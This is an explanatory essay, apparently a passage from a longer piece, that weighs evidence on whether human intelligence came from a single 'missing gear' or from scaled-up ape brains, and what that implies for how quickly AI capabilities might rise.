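He gave 40 percent to the idea that advanced cultural skills aren't very useful until an animal's other abilities are good enough. Perhaps animals copy one another too inaccurately for knowledge to last, or perhaps culture is useful mainly in large groups. He gave the remaining 15 percent to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general and social abilities to build on. For example, infants may learn language easily because of machinery that an animal with a weaker mind could not have evolved.

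In Ngo's view, both of these alternatives favour a rapid rise in AI. If culture suddenly becomes valuable once other abilities reach a certain level, AI might pass a similar threshold. If strong general abilities make cultural skills easier to acquire, developers might add those skills quickly once AI has those abilities. He therefore assigned a 55 percent probability to explanations that point towards a rapid rise and 45 percent to the one that supports Christiano, though he described these estimates as very rough.

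He also looked for other cases in which evolution had missed an important leap for a long time. Two possible examples are multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, in which many of the main animal groups appeared within a fairly short period. Invasive species and runaway sexual selection also bring sudden changes, but he thought these were better described as changes in the objective, which is how Christiano explains the human case.

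Ngo's greater doubt was whether developers would find a simple improvement quickly. Evolution may have gone millions of years without making one, and people could also take a long time to find one. He suspected that if we had never seen an example of cultural learning, we wouldn't have predicted huge gains from it in chimpanzees.

Christiano could reply that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, even those where people overlooked big ideas. Ngo thought machine learning might be different, because researchers don't understand well what training builds inside a network, so their intuitions are a poor guide to which high-level ideas matter. He suggested comparing AI with fields where an essential resource was getting exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing.

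Training may also produce abilities that aren't quite what researchers wanted, which Ngo called capabilities misspecification. Developers might know exactly which ability they want but be unable to give good feedback on it or build an environment that requires it. They would then train on whatever was easiest to measure and hope the skills generalized, so aiming for useful AI would help much less. Learning on the job may be a current example, since a model trained to predict text and pass tests within a single session gets little practice at it.

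How likely developers are to neglect something also depends on how evenly they search. Christiano told Yudkowsky that the leading projects have already found the easy improvements, so large gains from a single trick are hard to find. He also predicted that enormous investment would make it hard for anyone to pull ahead. Yudkowsky answered that inventions often come from the edge of a crowded field, and that the Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for very little of the world's spending on vehicles. Investment in AI has since grown enormously, which supports Christiano's view, although much of it goes into one general kind of system.

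Ngo found the argument from changing selection pressures plausible but far from fully convincing. Writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Pope's objection: learning that dies with the animal

Pope (2023) raises a more radical objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI abilities increase suddenly, usually outpacing the methods meant to keep the AI safe. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that the essay won the $50,000 first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The essay mainly argues that the relationship between evolution and human learning has no parallel in AI training.

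Evolution changes a species' genes a little in each generation, while brains learn throughout life. In Pope's account, an animal's learning is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. Humans can use culture to pass on part of what they learn. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates per person for each step evolution takes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

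This estimate assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, which would be hard to check. But even if it were worth only a thousandth as much, culture would still be more than 100 times faster.

If Pope is right, explaining the human takeoff doesn't require a late change in brain design. On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but the improvement had little effect until knowledge could build up across generations. Humans have such wide abilities because each generation, partly through science, has broadened what the next can learn from. A jump in achievement would then not be evidence that individual brains suddenly became more capable.

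Pope argues that AI training does not waste learning on a comparable scale. A model's weights keep what it learns in training, and developers spend most of their computing power on one large run instead of spreading it over millions of tiny ones. They start each new model from scratch, but each one uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent as much as the new one, so perfect reuse of their training would add little.

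Pope argues that once we understand why humans took off and see that the cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI. He imagines a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes exploded, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from this. Pope does think a fast takeoff could happen, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they seek out new training data for themselves, but he expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture was.

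The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if civilization had taken millions of years of steady gains to reach this point, we would surely have taken that as some reason to expect gradual progress in AI. The rapid rise that did happen must therefore be some evidence against gradual progress. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Pope's claim was also conditional on knowing the cause of the rise, just as a falling barometer is no evidence about the weather if we know that somebody put it in a vacuum chamber.

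So the objection depends on knowing why humans became so much more capable than chimpanzees, and it is doubtful that we do. Young chimpanzees learn skills by watching their mothers, so some learning already outlives the animal. If a better way of passing on knowledge would have been so valuable, we need to know why evolution didn't produce one much earlier. The cause may instead have been a particular skill, such as controlling fire or using symbols, which would look much more like a missing gear. Perhaps our ancestors could already pass on plenty of knowledge but had little worth passing on until they had that skill.

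Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble culture. AI that contributes to AI research is like people working out how to train other people, and AI that gathers its own training data is like people preparing lessons for their children. If an AI could suddenly do a researcher's job, at machine speed and in many copies, he sees no reason why it wouldn't speed up development by orders of magnitude. Feedback would cause this jump, and the AI that started it might not need a new component. A comment under the *Response* defends the landmine example by arguing that situations that look alike can have completely different causes. They can, but Mowshowitz has at least named a cause that the two cases might share.

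The AI programmer that doesn't retain what it learns is another problem for Pope's argument. Every day, many copies of a model lose what they learned during a session, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can save the transcripts and train the next model on them, and a model learns very little in a single session compared with its training. Still, the fact that training preserves its results doesn't prove that AI wastes no learning elsewhere.

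One can also reject the evolutionary analogy and still think that present AI lacks something. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls evolution "not a great analogy" for AGI in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, he prefers to imagine an intelligent designer who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. Byrnes also pointed out in 2023 that language models, unlike humans, were incapable of autonomous learning, and said we should expect future models to acquire it at some point. Reinforcement learning now provides part of this ability in fields where a checker can score the results. Researchers can look for it in AI directly, without first settling what happened in human evolution.

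### Which premises survive

The human and chimpanzee lineages split recently in evolutionary terms, but there was still time for a long series of changes. Their brains are broadly similar. Human achievements are vastly greater, but much of that difference built up after our brains had reached roughly their present form.

The human case supports only a weaker form of the claim that a small change in design can produce very general ability. Evolution got from an ape's mind to a general one in a few million years without a separate adaptation for every subject, so general ability can't require one for each. But none of these writers shows that a single change mattered far more than the others, or that the decisive change was in the brain. The prediction about AI could still be right. Developers, unlike evolution, aim for useful systems, so they are less likely to neglect an improvement for long.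 Ngo gives good reasons to think they still could, but we can't infer from the human case how likely that is.

A missing gear and a late start of selection can both be part of the explanation. The late start would explain only why culture and technology took so long to appear, and the missing gear only why so few changes had such a large effect once selection favoured them. Cultural learning, for example, might have been within reach of an ape's brain for a long time without bringing much advantage, and then have made memory, planning and social skill far more valuable once selection began to favour it. Christiano's reply is compatible with this, since he allows that simple changes could greatly improve a chimpanzee.

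There may also have been no gear. Strong new selection could have produced many modest improvements over 200,000 generations, and the living species would look the same either way. The late start has somewhat better support, because it follows from how natural selection generally works. But Ngo gave it less than even odds of being the main explanation, and nobody in this exchange offers direct evidence of when selection for culture began. To find out whether there was a gear as well, we would need to know what changed in the human brain and how many changes it took.

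## Whether the human brain is an enlarged ape brain

The average human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, three times as much as a chimpanzee's. This difference supports scaling only if the extra tissue is mostly the same kind that apes have. A missing gear would be something an ape's brain lacks and would still lack if it were larger. Weight alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because an elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as ours. Neuroscientists have therefore tried to count neurons, the cells that process and pass on signals.

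### Counting the neurons

Some regions of the brain are much more crowded with neurons than others, so estimates based on a few thin slices can be badly wrong. In 2005 the Brazilian neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that avoids this problem, the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a uniform soup. As *All brains are made of this* explains, researchers break up preserved tissue in a detergent solution that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. They stir the fluid, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and use the fluid's total volume to calculate how many nuclei it holds. Nearly every cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. To find how many are neurons, researchers stain the nuclei for NeuN, a protein typical of neurons. If the fluid holds 100 billion nuclei and half of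 them contain NeuN, the tissue had about 50 billion neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, they are too rare to affect the totals for large structures.

The counts showed that brain size increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of mammals. *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) found that a tenfold increase in neurons makes a primate brain about 11 times as large but a rodent brain 35 times as large, because rodent neurons also get bigger. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares the capybara, a giant rodent whose 75-gram brain has 1.6 billion neurons, with the capuchin monkey, whose 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms.

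Her team counted an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the 93 billion that the primate rule predicts for a brain of this size. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language, makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass. It has about 16 billion neurons, or 19 percent of the total, much the same share as in many other mammals. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable for its number of neurons but otherwise built as expected.

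The match is looser than the totals suggest. For the cortex alone, the rule predicts 25 billion neurons, but the human cortex has 16 billion, 36 percent fewer. The rule also comes from data on monkeys and other small primates whose brains weighed less than 100 grams, so applying it to the human brain is a long extrapolation.

Apes would be a better test, but their neuron counts are partly inferred. Herculano-Houzel describes cell counts from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, in orangutans and one gorilla. Her team used these counts to predict the size of each animal's cerebellum and cortex, and the predictions matched the actual sizes. In *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) therefore concluded that apes follow the same rules as other primates. By these estimates, a gorilla has roughly 30 billion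 neurons, about a third as many as a person. The difference is smaller in the cortex. Lila Cart, writing for the brain-mapping project Eyewire, gives gorillas 8 to 9 billion cortical neurons, and *Are Oligodendrocytes the Culprits or Victims in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of the brain's supporting cells, gives chimpanzees half as many as humans.

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all from men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) used their standard deviation of 8.1 billion to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the male average of about 73 to 99 billion. The only comparable study he found, of five women aged 71 to 84, puts their average between 61 and 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter than the men's, but among the five women there was no clear relation between brain weight and number of neurons. Estimates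 for the cortex disagree even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with apes for the whole brain, since even 61 billion neurons is about twice the estimate for a gorilla. It matters more for the cortex, because the lowest of the three averages is only slightly above the gorilla's. Counts for whales are also uncertain. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that counts from tissue slices give whales and dolphins more cortical neurons than humans have, while isotropic fractionator results from related hoofed animals predict a few billion at most. If the slice counts were right, the number of cortical neurons could not by itself explain why people can do so much more than whales.

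Even a perfect cell count could not show that human and ape circuits work in the same way. Dissolving a brain to count its cells destroys every connection between them, so this method could not detect a new component that consisted of wiring.

### Capacity as the explanation

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a difference of quantity is enough to explain human intelligence. They reject what they call silver-bullet theories, which credit human success to one special faculty, such as grammar or the ability to infer what others are thinking. They propose that humans evolved a greater information capacity, meaning that the brain can store more information, and pass more of it between its systems, per unit of time. In their account, this improved memory, attention and learning together, and led to abilities that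 look like separate inventions.

If they are right, species should differ even on simple tests unrelated to language or social life, and they do. In one test, an animal sees three objects and gets food for tipping over the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while children aged three to five took 203 on average. Cats and raccoons still did no better than chance after 4,800 trials. Memory for items in a series fades about three times as fast in monkeys as in people, and about three times as fast in pigeons as in monkeys. When baboons had to repeat a sequence of locations, they did consistently better than chance only with three or four items, whereas people managed six.

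Slightly more memory could give a learner a new ability. If it can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB, it sees ABA and has no reason to think that AB repeats. With room for a fourth, it can notice the repetition and continue the pattern. Cantlon and Piantadosi explored this with a model that searches for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. A sequence has a pattern to learn if that program is shorter than the sequence itself. Very short sequences generally have no such program, so even an ideal learner could only memorize them. The model could detect patterns once it could use more than four or five items.

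They also cite a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognize only patterns that require a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can check that A and B alternate, but it can't check that a run of As is followed by equally many Bs, because the run might be too long for it to count. A small difference in memory therefore separates two kinds of ability. But the theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, so we can't use it to determine which kind of ability an ape's brain has.

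If this proposal is right, human intelligence needed no new component, only enough added capacity to cross a threshold where the benefits grew sharply, much as Fermi's pile needed only more uranium and graphite to sustain a chain reaction. The slow learning of other species is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because trial counts can't show whether an animal has less capacity or a worse method of learning. Chimpanzees needed about 11 times as many trials as the young children, with perhaps half as many cortical neurons, so for capacity to explain the gap, its benefits would have to grow much faster than the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel thinks they might, because neurons work in combination, but this is a conjecture. The children had also spent years playing games with adults. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the human advantage, and that capacity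 is hard to measure directly. Until someone can measure capacity separately from performance, it will be easy to credit it with anything a species does well.

Another problem is that they describe the physical change as a denser cortex, when neuron density stays about the same as primate brains grow. If our brains are three times as large as a chimpanzee's but have only twice as many cortical neurons, our cortex is probably less dense. An increase in the number of neurons is a better candidate for the physical change.

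### Changes besides size

Geneticists have found several genes that work only in humans and our extinct relatives. Three of the best studied are ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C, all of which arose as altered copies of older genes. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL increase the supply of the cells that produce cortical neurons. SRGAP2C causes synapses, the connections between neurons, to mature more slowly and become more numerous.

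In 2020, researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Dresden and their Japanese colleagues put ARHGAP11B into early embryos of marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are nearly smooth. They examined the fetuses about 50 days before they would have been born. The cortex was larger than normal and had begun to fold. It contained more of the stem cells that give rise to neurons, and more neurons in its upper layers. One gene can therefore enlarge a primate's cortex, but the experiment can't show whether it also makes the animal cleverer, because the team let none of them develop to birth. The best evidence about behaviour concerns a different gene, SRGAP2C. In 2021 a group at Columbia University reported that mice with this gene had more connections between cortical neurons and were better at learning to tell sensations apart.

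ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL probably matter by making the brain larger, so these small genetic changes are not a rival explanation to brain size. Similarly, *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of a DNA segment that appears many times in the human genome drove the growth in neuron numbers across monkeys, apes and humans. SRGAP2C is closer to a change of design, though the extra connections it produces are also an increase in quantity.

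The human brain also develops differently from an ape's. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, it owes its size and structure mainly to rapid fetal growth that continues into early infancy, which changes in a few genetic regulators made possible. Human children also mature slowly. Cantlon told the magazine Nautilus that a one-year-old monkey is as good as a three-year-old child at picking the cup with more food. Maturing slowly gives a large brain more time to learn from other people, and evolution can produce this delay by changing the timing of existing processes.

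Some differences in wiring also follow from size. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that in primates the number of cortical neurons with long-distance connections grows as N^0.841, where N is the total number of neurons in the cortex. Doubling N multiplies the long-distance neurons by only 1.79, so their share falls by about a tenth and the cortex relies more on local circuits. We should expect this shift in any primate whose cortex doubled its neurons, so finding it in a comparison of human and chimpanzee brains would not by itself indicate a special human adaptation.

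The most disputed region is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which is important for planning and self-control. Many researchers used to think that evolution had enlarged it disproportionately in humans. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that it has about 8 percent of all cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, but those other primates did not include apes. In *Spatial organization of neurons*, Semendeferi and colleagues (2011) compared how neurons are arranged in humans and apes. They concluded that the columns of neurons in the cortex had probably become wider and more numerous during human evolution, with more space for connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex.

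Both findings can be right, since a region can have its usual share of neurons but different connections between them. Prefrontal wiring is therefore a reasonable place to look for a new component. But nobody has shown that human reasoning depends on the wider columns.

### Differences between individuals

People differ greatly in what they achieve intellectually, even though their brains share one general design. Brain size explains little of this difference. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, and a 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put it at 0.24. Squaring these correlations shows that brain size is associated with about 9 percent of the variation in IQ by the first estimate and about 6 percent by the second.

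Yudkowsky pointed out that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could improve both brain size and test scores. Comparing siblings removes some of these influences. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2000 study that found no significant correlation between the two within families, but in 2019 James Lee and colleagues found one of about 0.18 in a much larger sample of roughly a thousand people. Herculano-Houzel also warns against applying the rule for species to individuals, because people with larger brains don't necessarily have more neurons. Experiments on animals give mixed results. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, found that guppies bred for larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* notes that laboratory mice with more neurons have not performed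 better, and describes the evidence from primates as ambiguous.

Since brain size matters so little, small differences in how a brain works might have large effects. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argues this from the case of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. Dai reasons that von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as a typical professor's, and that it can't have had independent improvements to many different modules. A similar gain in AI might therefore take only a few design tweaks, which a small project could find first through luck or slightly greater talent.

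Dai is surely right about the architecture, but the step to "a few" tweaks is doubtful. Large genetic studies link test scores and years of schooling to more than a thousand common variants, nearly all with tiny effects, so an exceptional person may have a lucky combination of variants rather than a single decisive advantage. Modest advantages also compound quickly if abilities multiply. Someone who is 10 percent better than a colleague at each of ten things would achieve 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times as much. Von Neumann is also used as an example because he was an extreme case among billions of people, so his combination of talent, education and opportunity is a poor guide to how easily anyone could reproduce it. He shows that a brain of standard design can be far more productive than usual, which is some evidence that tuning matters, but a typical professor's brain has no obvious missing part.

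*Missing gear for intelligence* also mentions Kanzi, describing him as much smarter than other chimps and suggesting that fine-tuning or "shallow" software can have large effects. Kanzi was in fact a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, and people around him used a keyboard of symbols from his infancy. He could understand spoken sentences, which is extraordinary for an ape. Cantlon and Piantadosi report, however, that he had trouble with phrases that joined several things, and that his own utterances were shorter than a two-year-old's. They also compare a child and a bonobo with similar language training. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's started at 1.15 and did not improve.

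Kanzi's upbringing may have mattered more than any peculiarity of his brain, but it is hard to tell from a single animal. Either way, his abilities count against the idea that an ape needs a redesigned brain to understand any sentences at all. They also suggest that the benefits of better training soon reach a limit in apes, because of either their capacity or a missing mechanism.

### Did larger brains bring rising returns?

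Yudkowsky took the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence for a bolder conclusion, that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. He reasoned that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have taken much less time.

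He then asked why the brain had grown at all, since it uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscle. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 percent. If more thinking would bring little further benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting (the Jevons paradox). A larger brain would in turn have made further improvements to its algorithms more valuable. He thought an AI might enter a similar loop if someone gave it vastly more computing power, but saw little way to estimate how likely this was.

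A simple model helps to test the inference. Suppose the benefit of adding one more unit of brain is a/s, where s is the brain's present size and a measures how useful thinking is. Returns then diminish as the brain grows. If each unit of brain needs an amount c of food, the brain should grow until a/s equals c, at a size of a/c. A brain three times as large could mean that a tripled, perhaps through better algorithms. But a could also triple because the animal's way of life changed and cleverness began to bring more food or more allies, which is close to Christiano's account of selection. Or a could stay the same while c fell to a third of its earlier value.

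There is some evidence that food limited the size of ape brains. The science writer Ed Yong (2012), in *Q: Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, describes research by Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, who concluded that apes can't eat enough to support a large brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors may have overcome this limit. Herculano-Houzel has proposed that they did it by cooking, which makes food yield more energy. If food was the limit, a larger brain of the same design could have been useful for millions of years before any ape could eat enough to support it. Yudkowsky's reason for ruling out simple enlargement would then fail, because an organ can't quickly evolve to be larger if the animal can't feed it.

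More available energy can't fully explain the growth in brain size, since the extra tissue had to be more useful than any other use the body had for the food. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the returns on brain size had not collapsed by the time brains were three times as large as an ape's. He is also right that reaching human intelligence did not take a hundredfold increase in size, whatever else changed. But we can't tell from the growth alone whether better algorithms were raising the returns, and fossil skulls preserve the size of a brain far better than its wiring.

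## Mental abilities proposed as uniquely human

If the human brain gained a new component as it grew, people should have some ability that apes lack. The main candidates are recursive syntax, reasoning about relations, shared intentionality and memory for sequences. To be a missing gear, one of these would have to be something apes do badly, and it would also have to make the abilities they already have, such as tool use and keeping track of allies, far more productive. Animal experiments mostly test whether apes lack an ability, and even that is difficult because an ape can fail a test for unrelated reasons.

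### Recursive syntax

Anyone who speaks a language can understand sentences that nobody has said before. Linguists explain this partly by recursion, which means applying a rule to its own results. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, gives the example of "great". Adding it to "grandmother" gives "great grandmother", which also names a relative, so we can keep adding "great" as many times as we like. We know what each of these phrases means, although nobody can have memorized them all.

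Noam Chomsky proposed that the machinery behind this is Merge, an operation that joins two items into one unit. Merge can then join that unit to another item. Merging "book" and "shop" gives {book, shop}, and merging this with "old" gives {old, {book, shop}}, a bookshop that opened long ago. But if "old" merges with "book" first, the result is {{old, book}, shop}, a shop that sells old books. The words and their order are the same, so the difference in meaning comes from the nesting. A few more steps produce "the owner of the old book shop", a noun phrase with another noun phrase inside it, and this can go inside "the sister of the owner of the old book shop".

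*The Faculty of Language* (Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, 2002) distinguishes a broad language faculty, which includes hearing, speech and concepts, from a narrow one, which contains only what is special to language. It proposes that the narrow faculty consists of recursion and its connections to the systems for sound and meaning. This is close to a missing-gear theory, because other animals have much of the broad faculty and one extra operation would turn it into language.

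Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) objected that the proposal leaves out everything in language that isn't recursive, such as sound patterns, grammatical agreement and most properties of words. Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied that they had offered recursion as a testable hypothesis about a core component. Much of this exchange was about whether recursion is unique to language, which matters less here than whether it is unique to humans. If people also use recursion in arithmetic and planning, it is a better candidate for a missing gear, provided that apes don't have it.

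The first animal experiments used strings of sounds. In 2004 Fitch and Hauser reported that small monkeys called tamarins noticed violations of an alternating pattern such as ABAB, but not of one such as AABB, in which a run of As comes before an equally long run of Bs. Two years later, nine of 11 starlings learned to tell the two kinds of pattern apart, though only after thousands of trials. They may have done it by counting, which requires no nesting.

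Matching pairs make a better test. A learner that sees two opening brackets of different kinds has to close the later one first, as in [ ( ) ]. In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues found that adults and young children adopted this nested order spontaneously, and that three rhesus monkeys did so after extra training. They concluded that the capacity is not unique to humans. But in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) taught adults both nested sequences and crossed ones, in which the earlier bracket closes first, as in [ ( ] ). The adults learned both but found the crossed order easier. If these tasks used the same mental processes as syntax, the nested order should probably have been easier, since it is much more common in languages. The monkeys' success is therefore weak evidence that they have anything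 like Merge.

Mélissa Berthet recorded wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo for 400 hours, capturing 567 single calls and 425 pairs, and filled in a 336-item checklist about the situation for every call (The New York Times, 2025). In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) inferred each call's meaning from the situations in which it occurred, much as computational linguists analyse words. They looked for compositional pairs, whose meaning depends on the meanings of the parts. In some compositional phrases the meanings simply add together, so a red lorry is both red and a lorry. In others, one part modifies the meaning of the other, so a toy lorry is not a lorry. Every type of bonobo call occurred in at least one compositional pair, and in three pairs one call modified the other.

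Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,323 recorded chimpanzee utterances in *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* and reported several ways in which pairing calls changes their meaning. Monkeys may do something similar. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning in sooty mangabey vocal sequences* (2026) reports that female mangabeys give a grunt followed by a twitter mostly while feeding, but a twitter followed by a grunt mainly alongside friendly behaviour towards infants.

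Klinedinst doubts that any of this demonstrates a rule. Each pair of calls may be a fixed unit with its own meaning, like a compound word whose origin everyone has forgotten. We know that English speakers use a rule because they understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it. No one has run an equivalent test on apes, and Klinedinst finds no general rule that covers the four compositional pairs reported in bonobos. For each of two possible rules in chimpanzees, only one pair fits unambiguously. *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees* (2023) showed that one pair, which chimpanzees give when they meet a snake, means something to listeners. Listeners looked longest at the loudspeaker when it played the whole pair, but a fixed unit would have the same effect.

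These studies weaken the claim that only humans combine meaningful sounds, but they hardly affect the claim about recursion. An animal can produce a pair by combining calls just once. Recursion would require it to treat the pair as a single item and combine that with something else, as we do when we add another word to "book shop".

The evidence from tool use is similar. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* found that chimpanzees' action sequences contained longer and more complex phrases than computer-generated controls. But their nesting was no deeper than in controls where each action depended only on what came just before.

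Kanzi, the bonobo who learned to understand spoken English, is the most informative case. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that he responded differently to "put oil in tomato" and "put tomato in oil", so he must have used word order. The linguist Robert Truswell concluded from the same records that Kanzi struggled when he had to treat several words as a unit within a sentence. We would expect this of an animal that could use word order but lacked Merge, although Kanzi is only one animal.

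### Reasoning about relations

A key is to a lock as a password is to an account. To see this, we have to ignore what the things look like and compare the roles they play. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that no other animal makes such comparisons. They accepted that animals perceive relations, for instance that two pictures are the same or that one branch is thicker than another, but argued that only humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of abstract roles and relations between relations. They claimed that this difference affects nearly every kind of thinking, including tool use and understanding other minds, and that language or culture alone can't explain it.

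The standard test is relational matching. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two identical circles, and then has to choose between two identical stars and a square with a triangle. Neither pair contains a circle, so the animal has to notice that the stars match each other, as the circles do.

In a 2001 experiment, two baboons learned a version of this test with 16 small pictures in each display, but they did worse when the displays contained fewer pictures. Penn and colleagues thought the baboons were matching displays by how varied they were. We can measure variety as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the display that each kind of picture makes up. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4, but for two pictures the values are 0 and 1. An animal that sensed only how varied a display was would therefore find the test much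 harder with two pictures, while one that understood "same" and "different" should find it just as easy.

Later results weakened this objection. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons had learned the test with only two pictures, after many thousands of trials. In a 2015 experiment, two crows that had practised matching only by colour, shape and number passed the test without any training in relational matching. One of the experimenters, Edward Wasserman, had suggested in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), a commentary on Penn and colleagues, that animals might reason about relations if they first had the experiences that prepare children to do it.

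Young children also do badly at this test. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which preschoolers preferred to match objects rather than relations, but four-year-olds passed after practice on a simpler matching task, without any spoken hints. A child who passes only after this practice presumably already had the ability but was paying attention to something else. The same may be true of some animals that fail.

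An experiment on belief revision, published in 2025 by Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues, tests the claim in a more natural way. Chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda had to choose which of two boxes contained food. They received a clue in favour of one box, chose it, and then received a clue in favour of the other. They were more likely to change their minds if the second clue was stronger, for example if they saw the food after only hearing a rattle. When the experimenter showed them that a stone had made the rattle, they gave that clue less weight. The stone is evidence about other evidence, which is a relation between relations. The result therefore counts against the strict version of Penn and colleagues' claim, though the chimpanzees might simply have learned that boxes containing stones rattle.

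A 2026 study by Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested whether Kanzi, a bonobo, could follow pretence. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the cup that still held imaginary juice about two thirds of the time. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he usually chose the real juice, so he was keeping track of the pretend juice while knowing it was not there. This counts against the broader idea that apes can't represent an object as something other than what they perceive. But Kanzi had an unusual upbringing, so other bonobos might not be able to do the same.

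The results suggest that apes and some other animals can reason about relations to a modest extent, usually after much more help than a child needs. None of them comes close to open-ended analogy, such as a physicist thinking of an atom as a solar system.

### Shared intentionality

Two people carrying a table downstairs share a goal, and each knows that the other shares it. If one stops, the other will ask what is wrong. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this shared intentionality, and he believes that humans differ from other apes mainly in their skill and motivation for it. Chimpanzees hunt together and form alliances, but he thinks each one pursues its own goal while taking into account what the others do.

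In a 2006 experiment, Felix Warneken, Tomasello and a colleague had an adult play cooperative games with children under two and with three young chimpanzees. Partway through, the adult stopped. Most of the children tried at least once to get the adult to join in again. None of the chimpanzees did, although they had cooperated well on some of the tasks.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the largest test of the idea, in which 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half were given the same tasks. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out how tools function. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or pointing, and judging what someone was trying to do. If people were simply more intelligent in general, the children should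 have done better than the apes at everything.

| Group | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks but about twice as good at the social ones. The gap was widest in copying. When an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube to get at the contents, the children did the same, while the apes tended to break it or use their teeth. These results are evidence, though not conclusive, against explanations based on a general increase in information capacity. The children were very young and many of the apes were much older, so greater capacity could have made up for the children's fewer years of experience.

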